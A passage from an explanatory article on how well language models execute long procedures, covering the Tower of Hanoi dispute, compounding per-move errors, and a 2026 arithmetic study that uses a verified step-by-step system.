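Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other 440 positions were poor. Newton's law appears in many texts, so the models probably had difficulty recognizing that it applied.

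### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested long procedures on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves therefore slightly more than doubles with each disk, and the total is 2ⁿ − 1:

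| Disks | 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 7 | 127 | 255 | 1,023 | 4,095 | 32,767 |

Reasoning models from early 2025 solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but began to fail at seven or eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that they broke the rules or repeated earlier positions, and wrote much less once the puzzles became too hard. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted the results as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning.

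Critics replied that a full list of moves can be too long to write. At five tokens per move, 15 disks would require about 164,000 tokens. But length doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 moves, and with ten disks they made it within the first 100, when they still had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the experiment.

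Another criticism concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which groups have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. Some of the starting positions in the test had no solution, so failures on them can't be used to judge a model's ability. The Tower of Hanoi results don't have this problem.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between, only one legal move doesn't involve that disk. The solution is long, but each move is simple to choose, whereas other puzzles have short solutions that are much harder to find.

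Small error rates also compound over a long list of moves. If a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 127 moves in 28 percent of attempts, 255 moves in 8 percent and 1,023 moves almost never. The number of solved puzzles can therefore drop suddenly even when the error rate per move stays the same. A model with that error rate still does not execute the procedure reliably.

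The comment also reports a preliminary test in which several of the same models wrote a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks instead of listing the moves. They did this very accurately, in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models could state the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out. They may also have remembered the program from their training text, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

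### One pass, written steps and programs

These experiments involve three ways of executing an algorithm:

| Method | What the network produces | Where the intermediate results are | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The answer | In the network's internal vectors | 36 + 59 |
| Written steps | One step after another | In the text, which the network reads back | Listing every move in the Tower of Hanoi |
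| Program | Instructions | In the computer that runs them | A program for 15 disks |

The scores from the Apple experiment are out of date, and newer models carry out some long procedures far more reliably. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models in October 2026 on 220 arithmetic problems, which were sums of 10- to 1,000-digit numbers and products of 2- to 20-digit numbers. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and made mistakes only on sums of 300- or 1,000-digit numbers.

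The test had 20 sums at each of those two lengths, about 26,000 columns of digits in total. GPT-6.1 Sol got three sums wrong, or roughly one failure per 8,700 columns. By comparison, the early 2025 models typically made their first mistake in the Tower of Hanoi, a different task, within 100 moves. GPT-6.1 Sol's errors are hard to notice because the three wrong answers were complete and looked just like the correct ones.

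Mohsenvand also built a system that never makes such errors. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that can read images, with a trained add-on. An ordinary program lays out the problem on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time. In one forward pass, the model gives a digit, a carry or borrow, and the next operation. The program writes these down, passes only this information to the next step, and moves to the next cells.

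The model can therefore encounter only 2,446 different views, however long the numbers are. Addition accounts for 242 of them, which are the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, plus those with blank cells. Mohsenvand checked every view and proved that the system is correct at every length if the model handles every view correctly and the surrounding program is correct. The system solved all 220 problems.

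The same proof does not work for an ordinary chain of thought. Mohsenvand constructed models that pass any given finite set of tests but fail on a longer run. These models look up each step correctly, but an attention head adds a small error that grows with the amount of earlier text until it changes the answer. For a model that reads its earlier steps, good results on long sums are therefore strong evidence of reliability but not a guarantee.

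In *Sketchpad*, the designer supplied the procedure and trained the model on every step. Before this training, Qwen3.5-0.8B got only 12 of the 2,446 views right, so it had not learned these steps in this format during its general training.

A model's success with written steps or programs is also weak evidence about what it computes in a single forward pass. Even with several digits per token, a 1,000-digit answer takes hundreds of passes, and each one can use the text already written. Each pass could apply a single column rule or a collection of heuristics that happens to be reliable on small pieces. Models are much more limited when they cannot write down intermediate results, as in the star-graph searches.
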